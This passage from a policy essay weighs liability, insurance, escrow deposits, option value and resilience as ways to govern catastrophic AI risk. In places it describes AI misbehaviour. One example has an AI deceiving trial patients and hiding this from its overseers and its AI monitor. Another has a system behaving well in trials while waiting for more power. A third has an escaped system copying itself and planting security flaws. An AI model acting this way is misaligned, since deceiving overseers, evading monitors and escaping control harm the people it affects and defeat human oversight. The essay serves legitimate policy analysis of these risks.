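Strict liability, which Weil prefers for other reasons, does slightly worse here than negligence. A careful developer owes nothing under negligence, so taking the precaution would remove its whole expected loss of $500 million instead of half. The developer would therefore spend up to $500 million, but only on precautions that a court would later recognise as reasonable care. It would not pay for the $1 billion precaution under either rule.

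Liability gives developers even less reason to take precautions that limit the size of an accident. Suppose a monitoring system would leave the chance of an accident at 1 in 1,000 but catch it early enough to cut the harm from $10 trillion to $5 trillion. Society would again gain $5 billion in expectation, but the developer would gain nothing because it would go bankrupt either way.

The victims might recover much less than $500 billion, because most of an AI company's market value comes from profits investors expect in the future, and those expectations would probably collapse after a catastrophe. This matters more for compensation than for deterrence, since the shareholders lose their $500 billion either way. An expected government bailout would weaken deterrence as well, because it reduces what a company stands to lose. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* calls this effect charity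 hazard.

### Can tort law do most of the work?

Van der Merwe and colleagues consider tort law subsidiary to regulation but see strengths in it. Courts can adapt to a new technology case by case, and an industry would find it harder to win over judges in 50 states than one federal agency. Possible damages also add to any fine a company would pay for breaking a regulation. But a case can take years or decades to reach judgment, and most viable claims settle first, so courts make new law slowly. Judges also sometimes limit damages for very large harms because they consider "enormous" or "indeterminate" liability unfair. A developer might therefore keep part of its $500 billion even after losing in court.

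Weil accepts that existing tort law fails to deter very large harms, but he disagrees that this makes tort law subsidiary, because he thinks legislatures and courts can change the law of damages. To address the problem of delay, he argues that a legislature could announce strict liability and punitive damages before the first case arises, since companies respond to what they expect to pay. On innovation, he argues that a government that values AI's wider benefits should subsidise them directly instead of excusing developers from liability for the harm they cause.

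One of tort law's main advantages is that it already applies without a new vote in Congress. Weil's answer to the problem of delay would lose that advantage, because his version of liability would probably need legislation, which would compete with regulation for legislators' time. A liability statute might still be easier to pass than regulation, since it doesn't require anyone to agree on a list of precautions.

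Weil concedes that some harms would escape even a reformed tort law. Suppose Meta published a model's weights, Chinese developers learned from them, and OpenAI responded to the competition by rushing out a dangerous system. No court would hold Meta liable for the result. A developer may also be unable to keep out hackers who work for a foreign state, no matter how much it would owe for a theft. Weil would accept some direct regulation for both problems. He would also like countries, particularly the United States and China, to enforce one another's tort judgments, but he doubts they would agree.

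For catastrophes that could lead to a lawsuit, the dispute therefore depends on whether anyone can make a developer take into account the cost of harms larger than its assets. There are at least five proposals for doing this.

### Damages for near misses

Weil wants courts to award punitive damages, on top of compensation, for smaller accidents that might easily have become catastrophes. These damages would reflect the larger risk that the developer had been running. Courts could enforce such an award after a smaller accident, but not after a catastrophe.

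In his example, an AI system recruits patients for a risky drug trial by deceiving and coercing them, and hides this from its human overseers and the AI system that monitors it. A hundred patients each suffer $100,000 of harm, so compensation comes to $10 million. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected harm of $2 billion. It therefore awards each patient a further $20 million.

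This charges the developer the right amount only if every such deployment ends in a successful lawsuit. If some don't, the award has to be larger to make up for them. Let q be the chance of the catastrophe, L its size, and m the chance of a near miss for which the developer can pay. The developer's expected bill matches the expected harm if the award for each near miss is

q × L ÷ m.

If a catastrophe would cause $10 trillion in harm and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening, the expected harm is $100 million. Dividing that by a 1 in 10 chance of a near miss gives an award of $1 billion per near miss, which a developer worth $500 billion can pay.

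The method works only if near misses are fairly common. Since the award can't exceed the developer's assets, a near miss must be at least L ÷ A times as likely as the catastrophe, or 20 times here. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face may have provided a near miss of the right kind, because a court could ask how much worse the same failure might have been. But a system that behaved well until it could do enormous damage would provide none. Weil accepts this limit, saying in a discussion of his summary article, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, that his scheme deters large incidents only if smaller, more likely ones accompany them.

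A developer could also prevent near misses without reducing the risk of catastrophe. Suppose it trains the system not to deceive trial patients, and this cuts the chance of a near miss from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 but leaves the chance of catastrophe unchanged. Its expected damages fall from $100 million to $10 million, unless the court notices and raises the award to $10 billion. Weil would limit punitive damages to cases where the most cost-effective way to prevent the small harm would also have reduced the large risk, which the jury would also have to determine.

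The award also depends on the estimated probability of catastrophe. If one expert puts it at 1 in 10,000 and another at 1 in a million, the award could be $10 billion or $100 million. Weil replies that every policy for reducing AI risk rests on some estimate of its size, and that a jury at least knows how the system failed. This is true, but a regulator can often manage with a cruder estimate. The $1 billion precaution discussed earlier, which halves the chance of a $10 trillion harm, is worth its cost if that chance is above 1 in 5,000. An official deciding whether to require it needs to know only whether the risk is above that figure. A jury has to choose a specific probability because the award rises in proportion to it, but it doesn't have to choose the precaution, which the regulator could easily get wrong.

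American law would have to change too. Courts award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and they are wary of awards that greatly exceed compensation. In Weil's example, the punitive damages are 200 times the compensation. He also knows of no precedent for calculating them from harm that didn't occur. He argues that state courts have the power to make these changes, but that legislatures are more likely to.

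Near-miss damages are still ex post liability. A developer needs nobody's permission to release a model, and no official sets a safety standard.

### Making competitors pay the excess

If a frontier developer could not pay for all the harm it was responsible for, Friedman would require the other frontier developers to pay the rest. He takes the idea from state insurance guaranty associations, through which American insurers cover the obligations of a member that becomes insolvent. Each developer's share would depend on its risk, which a formula could estimate from its training compute, the number of parameters in its models and its AI revenue.

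Suppose there are five developers, each worth $500 billion. If one causes the $10 trillion catastrophe, its four competitors lose $2 trillion between them. Halving the 1 in 1,000 risk is therefore worth $1 billion to the competitors and $250 million to the developer. If the precaution costs $1 billion, the developer still wouldn't buy it alone, but the other four would gain by contributing, as the laundry gained by paying for the factory's filter. If it cost $2 billion, they would all reject it, even though it would reduce society's expected losses by $5 billion, because the whole industry's wealth covers only a quarter of the harm. Weil has a similar objection to joint liability, which he thinks would raise the largest harm victims could recover for by less than a factor of ten.

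The bargain also requires the competitors to know what precautions each developer is taking. Friedman expects them to agree on outside audits and to share tools for detecting and constraining dangerous behaviour in AI systems. They might also insure one another, as many of the largest American law firms do. He would add an antitrust exemption to remove any doubt that such cooperation was legal. But companies that guard their research closely might be slow to open it to competitors.

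The formula is a weakness of the scheme because Friedman wants safer companies to owe less, but compute, parameters and revenue mainly measure size. A large developer that spent heavily on safety would owe more than a small, reckless one. The formula could lower what careful companies owe only if it included a measure of safety practice, which someone would have to verify. The money might also be unavailable when victims needed it, since a catastrophe caused by one AI company would probably reduce the value of the others.

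Friedman spends more time on moral hazard. His main safeguard is to charge the other companies only after the responsible one has paid everything it can. He hesitates to apply this strictly, because bankruptcy could put a developer's staff and technology in the hands of a less scrupulous company. He also points out that moral hazard already exists, because the public bears any damages a company can't pay. Under his scheme, other companies would bear them instead, and they could monitor one another better than the public can.

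Shared liability works only if courts first hold developers liable, as Friedman acknowledges. It pays only claims that have succeeded, so it doesn't help a victim who can't prove which model was involved. It also operates mostly after harm has occurred. The rules that competitors negotiated among themselves would apply in advance, but no public authority would have written or approved them.

### The nuclear model

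A version of shared liability already exists for nuclear power. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 encouraged private companies to build reactors by limiting what they would owe after an accident. According to the NRC, the owner of each American site now carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme contribute up to about $158 million per reactor. The Congressional Research Service (2025) puts the total at $15.5 billion. A 5% surcharge can raise each reactor's contribution to $165.9 million and the total to about $16.3 billion. Beyond that, Congress decides whether to provide more relief.

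*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes something similar for "critical AI occurrences", meaning events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The developer would be strictly liable. Its liability would also be exclusive, so victims could sue the developer but not its suppliers or business customers. Victims wouldn't have to work out which company in the chain was at fault, and insurers wouldn't have to pay several defendants' legal costs for the same event. The law would also cap the developer's total liability, because insurers won't sell unlimited cover.

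Bankruptcy already limits what a company pays, so Trout argues that a liability cap well above its assets, combined with compulsory insurance up to the cap, would ease the judgment-proof problem by increasing the amount at stake. He also suggests that a cap far above about $200 billion would reduce how much AI companies do without making them more careful. For the developer worth $500 billion, these two pieces of advice conflict. Halving the 1 in 1,000 risk would be worth $250 million to it without a cap but only $100 million with a $200 billion cap, so the cap would give it less reason to take care. Trout's principle is sound, but the cap has to rise as the companies grow.

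Weil opposes the nuclear model for AI. He thinks it makes sense if liability is meant to compensate victims, but not if it is meant to prevent accidents. Regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, so the public takes on little risk by accepting losses above the cap. Nobody knows how to make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe, so he wants developers and their insurers to bear the risk of the worst outcomes. Tran notes that governments often act as reinsurer of last resort for nuclear accidents, and asks what would justify using public money this way for a private technology that doesn't clearly provide a public good.

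The nuclear scheme has handled a moderate accident well. After Three Mile Island, insurance adjusters advanced living expenses to families who had left the area. Insurers eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, roughly half of the $140 million of private cover then available. We can infer little from this about how the scheme would handle a loss of $10 trillion, which is about 600 times the present fund.

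Trout's better evidence concerns prevention. American Nuclear Insurers, the only pool that writes this liability cover, sends specialist engineers to inspect plants. A separate mutual insurer, owned by its policyholders, requires them to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects them and shares good practice. The institute once got a company's chief executive removed by showing the company's board and the NRC its warnings that had gone unheeded. This worked partly because the NRC could have shut the plant. The Act, republished by OpenJurist, also requires anyone who holds a reactor licence to carry the insurance. The nuclear precedent is therefore evidence that insurers can help a strong regulator, and Trout says they are not a full substitute for one.

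### Compulsory insurance

Weil would also require developers to carry insurance, with more coverage for models that have more dangerous capabilities. A developer that couldn't find an affordable policy, or raise enough capital to cover the risk itself, would be unable to deploy the system. This partly solves the winner's curse. An overconfident developer ignores the prospect of damages, but it has to pay the premium now, at a price set by a more cautious insurer.

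With unlimited cover and a well-informed insurer, insurance would solve the judgment-proof problem. The fair premium for a 1 in 1,000 chance of $10 trillion of harm is $10 billion. Halving that chance would cut the premium to $5 billion, so the developer would spend $1 billion on the precaution. But no insurer could pay $10 trillion. For the precaution to be worthwhile, the developer would need at least $1.5 trillion of cover on top of its own $500 billion of assets. The Price-Anderson Act requires operators of large reactors to buy the most liability cover that private insurers will offer, which is $500 million, or one three-thousandth of the cover the developer would need.

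Insurers would also have to tell a careful developer from a careless one. Van der Merwe and colleagues doubt that insurers could price such an uncertain and unprecedented risk, and note that some scholars think people exaggerate how closely insurers supervise their clients. Trout expects insurers to do better with catastrophes than with ordinary losses. Without past claims to rely on, they would have to study how an accident could happen, as nuclear insurers do. They would probably also have to pool their capital, and a pool has no competitors to undercut it or use its safety research for free.

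*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout's longer treatment, tests this by asking whether an insurer's efforts to reduce losses outweigh the carelessness that cover encourages. Some insurers have failed this test by underpricing risks to win customers or by rewarding clients for superficial compliance. He thinks a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, that covered a few large developers only for catastrophes would have the best chance of passing it with frontier AI. He doesn't expect one to form unless the law requires the insurance.

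Compulsory insurance, which Weil calls "a bit of a hybrid", is close to a licence. A developer must satisfy someone else before releasing a model, and the state must decide which models need cover, how much they need, and who may provide it. If the legislature bases the amount of cover on a model's dangerous capabilities, it also needs a way to measure them, as it would for direct rules. The main difference is that an insurer would judge the safety case and risk its own money, up to the policy limit.

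### Capital posted before deployment

If damages don't restrain developers, fear of a catastrophe might not either, even though their executives would suffer along with everyone else. Tan (2025, revised May 2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, shows how this could happen in a model of a race to artificial general intelligence (AI able to do all human cognitive work). Two competitors each decide whether to deploy first. The winner takes the whole prize, but both suffer the same loss if the system proves unsafe.

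Let V be the value of the prize, I the cost of deploying, π the chance that the system is safe, and D the loss to each competitor if it isn't. The leader's expected payoff is πV − (1 − π)D − I, and the follower's is −(1 − π)D. Both include the same expected loss, so the size of D doesn't affect which is better. Leading is better whenever V is greater than I ÷ π.

Suppose deployment costs $100 billion, the system has a 90% chance of being safe, and a failure would cost each competitor $10 trillion. Each would rather lead than let the other lead if the prize is worth more than about $111 billion. But deployment is worthwhile for the two combined only if the prize is worth more than about $2.3 trillion. If the prize falls between those figures, each competitor rushes to deploy even though deployment leaves the pair worse off in expectation.

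Tan's remedy is a penalty that only the leader pays. Before deploying, the leader would place capital in an escrow account with an independent custodian, or in a catastrophe bond, where a separate legal entity holds the money. It would recover the capital after a safe deployment and forfeit it for deploying without an independent safety certificate. The penalty has to apply before any catastrophe, because after the worst outcomes nobody would be left to collect it. In the model, a deposit of 2D, or $20 trillion in the example, would make the leader as cautious as society would want. Tan accepts that nobody could post this much, but argues that any deposit helps. A $500 billion deposit would raise the threshold from $111 billion to about $167 billion.

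In the model's equations, the leader loses its deposit only if its system turns out to be unsafe. Under Tan's written proposal, it loses the deposit for any uncertified deployment, even a safe one, which is a stronger deterrent. Under that rule, a $500 billion deposit would raise the threshold for deploying without a certificate to about $667 billion, and a $2 trillion deposit would raise it to society's threshold. No company could spare that much capital, and a competitor that expects to dominate the world might forfeit any deposit. Tan therefore also proposes dividing the prize, so that coming second is less disastrous.

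The result depends heavily on the assumptions that the winner takes everything and that waiting offers no protection from the other side's mistake. It also depends on Tan treating the competitors as sovereign states, because no authority above the United States and China could hold their deposits. A national regulator could hold deposits from companies, which could slow a race between companies in its own country.

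Tan argues that a minor disaster would not slow the race unless it changed what the competitors stood to gain or lose. Weil's near-miss damages would do that by charging the company responsible. Tan's deposit, unlike these damages, depends entirely on someone certifying the model beforehand. A regulator would have to decide which systems needed a certificate, and the certifier would have to decide which tests a safe system should pass. If the tests were poor, a dangerous model would pass and its developer would get the deposit back. The deposit is in effect a licensing rule with a fine for breaking it, collected in advance so that the developer can't escape the fine through bankruptcy. Someone who supports it has accepted ex ante regulation for the largest risks, and could consistently keep ordinary liability too. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*,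 found that combining the two is generally better than using either alone.

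## Which AI harms cannot be corrected afterwards, and what follows from that?

A developer that can't pay for a very large harm takes too little care to prevent it. This is a reason to add something to liability, but it doesn't show that a government should hold back a model's release. The government could allow the release, watch for damage and tighten the rules after the first accident, much as societies learned to manage cars. This approach fails only if nobody can correct the damage.

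### Large, fast, uncompensable and irreversible

Discussions of catastrophic AI risk often conflate four properties of harm. A harm is large if it causes many deaths or great financial losses. It is fast if most of the damage happens before anyone can respond. It is uncompensable if no payment would leave the victims as well off as before, however rich the developer is. It is irreversible if nothing done afterwards can undo it. The failure of a country's card payment system would be large and fast, but engineers could restore the system and banks could refund customers.

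Irreversibility is the hardest of these to define. Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, points out that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time runs only one way. He distinguishes two senses of the word. One concerns the value of staying flexible when the future is uncertain. The other concerns losses that nothing else can replace, such as the extinction of a species. A slow harm can be irreversible in either sense. Sunstein notes elsewhere that some greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for centuries, so climate change threatens to be irreversible for practical purposes although it is slow.

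Harms that cannot be corrected also differ in how many people they affect. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) sorts risks by that number and by whether the victims can recover. A fatal accident is irreversible for one person and a genocide for a whole people, while people can recover from even a major global recession. The proposal can leave the chatbot suicides to the courts because a developer can fix a chatbot after the first death, whereas a contagious pathogen goes on killing after everyone knows the cause. A legislator dividing AI risks therefore needs to ask whether a correction made after the first harm would come too late for most of the victims.

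### Five cases

| Case | Large? | Fast? | Uncompensable? | Irreversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic pathogen | Yes | Yes | Yes, for those who die | Yes |
| Released model weights | Not in itself | Yes | Depends on the use | Yes, for the release |
| AI system outside its developer's control | Possibly | Disputed | Depends on the damage | Disputed |
| Power-grid attack | Yes | Yes | Mostly no | Mostly no |
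| Mass job loss | Yes | Probably not | Partly | Disputed |

The dispute over the pathogen is mainly about how much an AI model would add to the danger. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect bioterrorists to find some use for language models. But they think this makes bioterrorism no more an AI risk than an internet risk, because information about bioweapons is already online. A pandemic that killed millions could also be endurable in Bostrom's sense, since he counts influenza, smallpox and AIDS among the disasters from which humanity has recovered and learned.

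Publishing a model's weights is irreversible because nobody can recall the downloaded copies, even if the model proves dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor call publication a shock, a sudden spread of abilities that may or may not lead to harm. How much the irreversibility matters depends partly on how soon other people would have had a similar model anyway.

People disagree most about whether an AI system's escape from its developer's control could be corrected. Bengio and colleagues think such a system might copy itself across servers around the world, as computer worms do, and plant security flaws in other software to exploit later, after which human intervention might no longer work. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception by AI systems as an engineering problem. They expect companies to give a system important work only after it has behaved well in less important work, and they think being able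 to examine its internals gives defenders an advantage. If they are right, an escape would resemble an outbreak of computer viruses, which is expensive but correctable. Past outbreaks can't settle the question because earlier worms couldn't plan.

After an attack on a power grid, engineers can restore the supply, and courts can put a price on most of the losses. Deaths during the outage are the exception. Anthropic's phrase "difficult to reverse" therefore describes a blackout better than "irreversible". Irreversibility is a weaker reason for putting cyberattacks under binding rules than their scale and the difficulty of finding someone who can be made to pay.

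Mass job loss would probably be slower, because businesses have to build products around a new ability and reorganise their work before they can dismiss many people. A government can replace lost income and change its policy if the first attempt fails. But slow changes can become permanent. Bengio and colleagues describe companies, governments and armies that hand more and more decisions to AI because those that keep paying people to check its work fall behind. Any of them could reverse a single step, but perhaps not the whole change once going back would mean losing to a competitor. The market layer is also poorly suited to job loss, because a worker whose employer replaces her with software has usually suffered no wrong that a court would recognise. She needs ordinary social policy, which neither layer provides.

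### The value of waiting to learn

Irreversibility can justify delay even for someone who is indifferent to risk. Economists first worked this out for land, when Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and a paper by Claude Henry from the same year showed that keeping a choice open has a value of its own. Fisher's *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997) sets out the simplest version. An owner decides in each of two periods whether to preserve a piece of land or develop it. Development is permanent, but she can still develop preserved land later. If she will know more about the land's value by the second period, preserving it now lets her act on what she learns. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* defines the term as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision.

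The same reasoning applies to a new AI model. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the model is safe, in which case it yields benefits worth 10 in each of two periods. If it is dangerous, it yields nothing and causes a permanent loss of 200. Deploying it now is worth

0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 200 = −2.

Now suppose that one period of testing would show whether the model is safe. Society gives up the first period's benefits, deploys the model in the second period if it passes, and otherwise drops it. This plan is worth

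0.9 × 10 = 9.

If the developer could withdraw a dangerous model at a loss of only 20, deploying it now would be worth 16, and waiting would forgo a period of benefits. The table also includes a loss of 150. In the last column, society waits but learns nothing, and a value of 0 means society never deploys the model.

| Loss if the model is dangerous | Deploy now | Wait and learn | Wait and learn nothing |
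|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | −2 | 9 | 0 |
| 150 | 3 | 9 | 0 |
| 20 | 16 | 9 | 7 |

With a loss of 150, a simple comparison of costs and benefits would approve immediate deployment, because its expected value is positive. Yet waiting is worth three times as much. If p is the chance that the model is dangerous, L the loss and b the benefit in each period, waiting to learn is better than deploying now when

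p × L > (1 − p) × b.

The left side is the expected loss that waiting avoids, and the right side is the expected benefit that society gives up during the delay. In this example, waiting is better if the loss is more than 90.

The result holds only if society learns something by waiting. If only deployment reveals the danger, society reaches the second period knowing no more. Deploying the model at that point would be worth 9 − 20 = −11, so society would do better never to deploy it. Fisher and the OECD both conclude that delay gains nothing if it brings no new information. The argument therefore supports testing the model and postponing deployment for as long as the tests take. There may be other reasons for a six-month pause in which nobody studies the model, but this argument doesn't support one.

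The tests can be imperfect, but they have to be fairly good. Suppose a test passes every safe model and catches 80% of dangerous ones. Waiting and then deploying whatever passes is worth 9 − 4 = 5. If the test catches only half of the dangerous models, the same plan is worth −1, and society should withhold the model even if it passes. Bengio and colleagues doubt that current tests can rule out a dangerous ability, and conclude that decisions based on them need large safety margins.

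A limited release is another way to learn. Suppose the developer first gives the model to a tenth of its users, which produces a tenth of the benefit. If a dangerous model would also do only a tenth of the damage, as is roughly true of bad tax advice, this plan is worth 7.9, nearly as much as a perfect test. But if the danger is help with a pathogen, a single malicious user among the first tenth could cause the whole loss of 200, and the plan would be worth −10.1.

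Option value may be small in practice. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value justified more conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions, such as how to value the forests' benefits to other countries. By contrast, in a survey of 158 people about water quality in an Iowa lake, the cost of committing before learning more was over 75% of the average amount they would pay for improvements. For an AI model, option value depends mostly on the chance of danger and the size of the loss, and both are unknown.

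### Trial and error

Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth, or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. People learned to manage car accidents, earthquakes and epidemics by reacting to them, but with an existential risk, he writes, "There is no opportunity to learn from errors." He therefore wants governments to anticipate new dangers and accept the moral and economic costs of preventing them. He doesn't expect markets to do this, since everyone benefits from a lower risk of extinction whether or not they paid for it.

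Narayanan and Kapoor reply that trial and error happens earlier, when little is at stake. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its makers would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with something important. This reply, like Weil's near-miss damages, is weak against a system that behaves well during its trials because it is waiting for more power.

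A commentary from IEET, a technology-ethics think tank, objects that a catastrophe is much more likely to kill a substantial part of humanity than all of it, which would leave survivors to learn from the mistake. This limits how far Bostrom's argument applies, but it does little to weaken the case for binding rules, because a government can reasonably refuse to accept a billion deaths as a way of learning.

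A more serious objection is that the argument can justify almost any precaution. Before the first atomic bomb test, some people worried that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. We now know that this was physically impossible, but Bostrom counts it as an existential risk because people have to act on what they know at the time. By that standard, any fear of extinction counts until somebody refutes it. Bostrom also writes that respect for national sovereignty is no legitimate excuse for failing to counter a major existential risk, which might license one country to bomb another's data centres. The bomb's designers did calculations to check their worry, then went ahead. Someone weighing option value would have recommended those calculations, since they were an easy way to learn before an irreversible step. Bostrom's argument shows that someone has to look for the danger in advance, but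 it doesn't show how much a society should give up while the answer is uncertain.

### Losses with no clear upper limit

The economist Martin Weitzman used the mathematics of fat tails to argue for concentrating on the worst outcomes in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2008; journal version 2009). In a fat-tailed probability distribution, outcomes become rarer only slowly as they get worse.

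A 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $1 trillion adds $1 billion to the expected loss. If each tenfold increase in the loss makes it a thousand times less likely, the next two increases add only $10 million and $100,000, and the total settles at about $1.01 billion. But if each tenfold increase makes the loss only ten times less likely, every increase adds another $1 billion, and the total keeps growing for as long as larger losses are possible.

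Weitzman expected fat tails because nobody knows enough about how the climate system works. Past observations can't narrow the estimates of damage very much, so even correctly updated beliefs must leave room for extreme outcomes. He argued that fat tails could easily matter more than discounting, which gives future losses less weight than present ones. In what he called the dismal theorem, the expected loss has no finite value, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis no longer works. If AI risks also have fat tails, much of the expected harm comes from events that no company could pay for.

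In a reply, Nordhaus (2010) stresses that the theorem holds only with fat tails and strong risk aversion. A ceiling on losses also makes a difference. If losses in the example could not exceed $1,000 trillion, the expected loss would be $4 billion, which is large, but a government could still compare it with the cost of a precaution. Weitzman (2011) told his critics that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the particular mathematics.

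Reason's *Wagging the "Fat Tail" of Climate Catastrophe* asks how much people should pay to avoid a tiny risk of total destruction. An infinite expected loss gives no usable answer, because it would justify spending everything on climate change, but also everything on engineered pathogens and everything on uncontrolled AI. Narayanan and Kapoor object that calculations with infinities tend to produce absurd conclusions. They also think nobody can estimate AI risks well enough to do such calculations. Insurers can estimate the risk of car accidents from past accidents, and poker players can work out the odds from the rules. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have no past cases or known rules to work from, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. This is a good reason to distrust any precise figure, but it doesn't show that the risk is small, because someone who can't estimate a risk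 can't rule out a high one.

Many treaties and statutes address the same worry with a precautionary principle. Under a common version, a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to put off preventing serious or irreversible damage. Critics reply that precautions have risks too. A country that rejects nuclear power out of caution may burn more coal, and the principle seems to forbid both.

*Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) offers two narrower principles. When a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know its size or likelihood, they should pay to keep the option of preventing it later. When the worst case is catastrophic, they should take special precautions against it. Treating prevention as an option partly answers the critics, because an option can cost too much. In the two-period example, a perfect test is worth up to 9, so society should not pay more than that for it.

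### What regulation can't give back

Delay can also cause irreversible harm. If a model would help to develop a cure, some patients will die while officials examine the model, and no later approval will help them. The two-period example accounts for this by including the benefits that society loses by waiting. If a safe model yielded 30 a period instead of 10, deploying it now would be worth 34 and waiting to test it would be worth 27. The OECD makes a similar point about climate policy, where society can neither recover the money it spends on cutting emissions nor reverse the warming.

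Market power may also be hard to undo. Narayanan and Kapoor criticise what they call nonproliferation, which includes licences to build or distribute powerful models and bans on publishing their weights. Such rules would leave fewer companies in the market. If many products then relied on the same model, an attacker could exploit one flaw in all of them, as worms did with Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Only the approved companies' researchers would have the deep access that safety research needs, so society might learn less about the danger.

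*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), a later Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Kapoor and Narayanan, adds the growth of state power to these harms. Governments did not have to rebuild their controls on nuclear weapons every few years, and inspectors had a physical material to control, enriched uranium. AI has no equivalent, and other powerful technologies will follow it. Kapoor and Narayanan expect demands for government approval of releases to escalate into demands for restrictions on open-weight models, and perhaps on where researchers may travel. They fear a permanent expansion of government power over what people may build, publish and study.

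By one definition, an intervention is extraordinary to the extent that it acts on anticipated harm, restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal democratic procedure. Binding rules above the capability thresholds would act on anticipated harm by design. They would restrict developers because of what criminals might do with their models, which the developers aren't directly responsible for, although a developer that loses control of its own system is directly responsible. The rules would not bypass democratic procedure if a legislature passed them, which is a reason to prefer a statute to an emergency order.

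Their historical examples give mixed support to the fear that controls become permanent. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations rolled these restrictions back, and encryption became the basis of online banking. But terrorism with dynamite led to an expansion of FBI surveillance that the country accepted. Overregulation is easier to correct than a pandemic because a legislature can repeal a bad licensing rule, though it can't restore the years lost under it. This difference matters most when the rule is narrow and the benefits lost are modest.

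Narayanan and Kapoor also argue, on principle, that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that predictions of an AI takeover are controversial. This objection is weaker for pathogens, since people who disagree about superintelligence can still agree that nobody should help a terrorist make a pathogen.

### Resilience instead of restriction

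Kapoor and Narayanan would put most of the effort into resilience, preparing society to withstand and recover from harm wherever it starts. This preparation happens in advance, but nobody has to predict which model will cause the harm. In the two-period example, if better defences cut the loss from 200 to 20, deploying at once becomes better than waiting.

Kapoor and Narayanan's best evidence comes from computer security. In the internet's early years, worms caused billions of dollars in damage and 15-year-olds brought down leading shopping sites. Companies responded by paying people to report flaws, improving their browsers and operating systems, and issuing fixes faster. Governments didn't restrict access to computers. Automated tools that find software flaws far faster than people can have been freely available for years, and defenders have benefited because they have better access to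 their own systems than attackers do. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that attackers had the advantage for a time. They want similar help for hospitals, schools and power grids before AI gives attackers the advantage again.

They would guard against biological attacks by screening orders for synthetic DNA, tracking dangerous materials and paying trusted experts to look for gaps in these controls. An attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as advice, so these measures work whether the advice came from an AI model or a textbook. If someone stole a model's weights or trained a similar model cheaply, a rule that relied on keeping models away from attackers might fail completely, but these measures would still work.

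Resilience needs money and cooperation from many institutions, and Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the US government has done little to provide either. They also accept that voluntary testing before release could help by giving defenders more time. This adds to the argument from option value, because a delay may be worthwhile even if nobody learns anything about the model, as long as people use the time to repair their systems.

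Bengio and colleagues also call for better defences but warn that AI systems will eventually be able to get round the ones people build. Defences that rely on more powerful AI would require making that AI safe first. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to the first of the two Knight essays, accepts that the effects of AI may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes it a normal technology. It grants that the essay's policy conclusions may still be right, because a country facing an abnormal technology would endanger itself by slowing its own defences.

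The case for resilience is strongest for harms that most people can recover from and that leave most systems repairable. It covers a power-grid attack, most other cyberattacks, and much of the harm from job loss, for which Narayanan and Kapoor recommend protecting fair labour markets. It also gives governments a reason to prepare for the release of model weights instead of relying on preventing it. However, a review in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, notes that Narayanan and Kapoor's case against restriction does not extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes and labour displacement.

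Resilience against a pandemic pathogen is necessary but not sufficient. Vaccines and treatment could save many people, but not the first victims, and they might not work. Bostrom cites Australian researchers who were trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice and accidentally created one that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. The most useful measures would stop an attacker before the pathogen is released, and DNA screening does this reliably only if every supplier takes part. A law requiring them to take part would also be regulation in advance of harm, but of a different industry. It could make rules for AI developers less necessary, but the reason for it would be the same, that the harm cannot be corrected afterwards.

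Resilience protects least against an AI system that could defeat the defences themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this risk speculative, but they acknowledge that some of their proposals, such as encouraging open releases, could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend pursuing those proposals cautiously for now and being ready to change course. That advice is sound only if a warning comes in time to act on it, and a country can't take back a dangerous model's weights once it has allowed their release.

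## Have voluntary safety frameworks failed?

A country that waits for warnings depends on AI developers to notice a dangerous capability and withhold the model. Developers do this mainly under voluntary safety frameworks, their own published policies on which capabilities trigger which safeguards.

A voluntary safety framework can fail because the developer breaks it, weakens it by rewriting an inconvenient promise, or follows it and causes harm anyway. Penalties discourage a developer from breaking its promises, and a statute stops it from rewriting them. Neither remedy helps if the promises were inadequate to begin with, because a law that copied them would have the same flaws.

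### How a framework works

Under a voluntary safety framework, a developer names a dangerous capability, tests its models for it, adds safeguards to any model that has it, and stops if the safeguards are inadequate. One aim was to create urgency, according to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who developed the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A company that has publicly called a model unsafe to train without certain safeguards has a reason to build them quickly.

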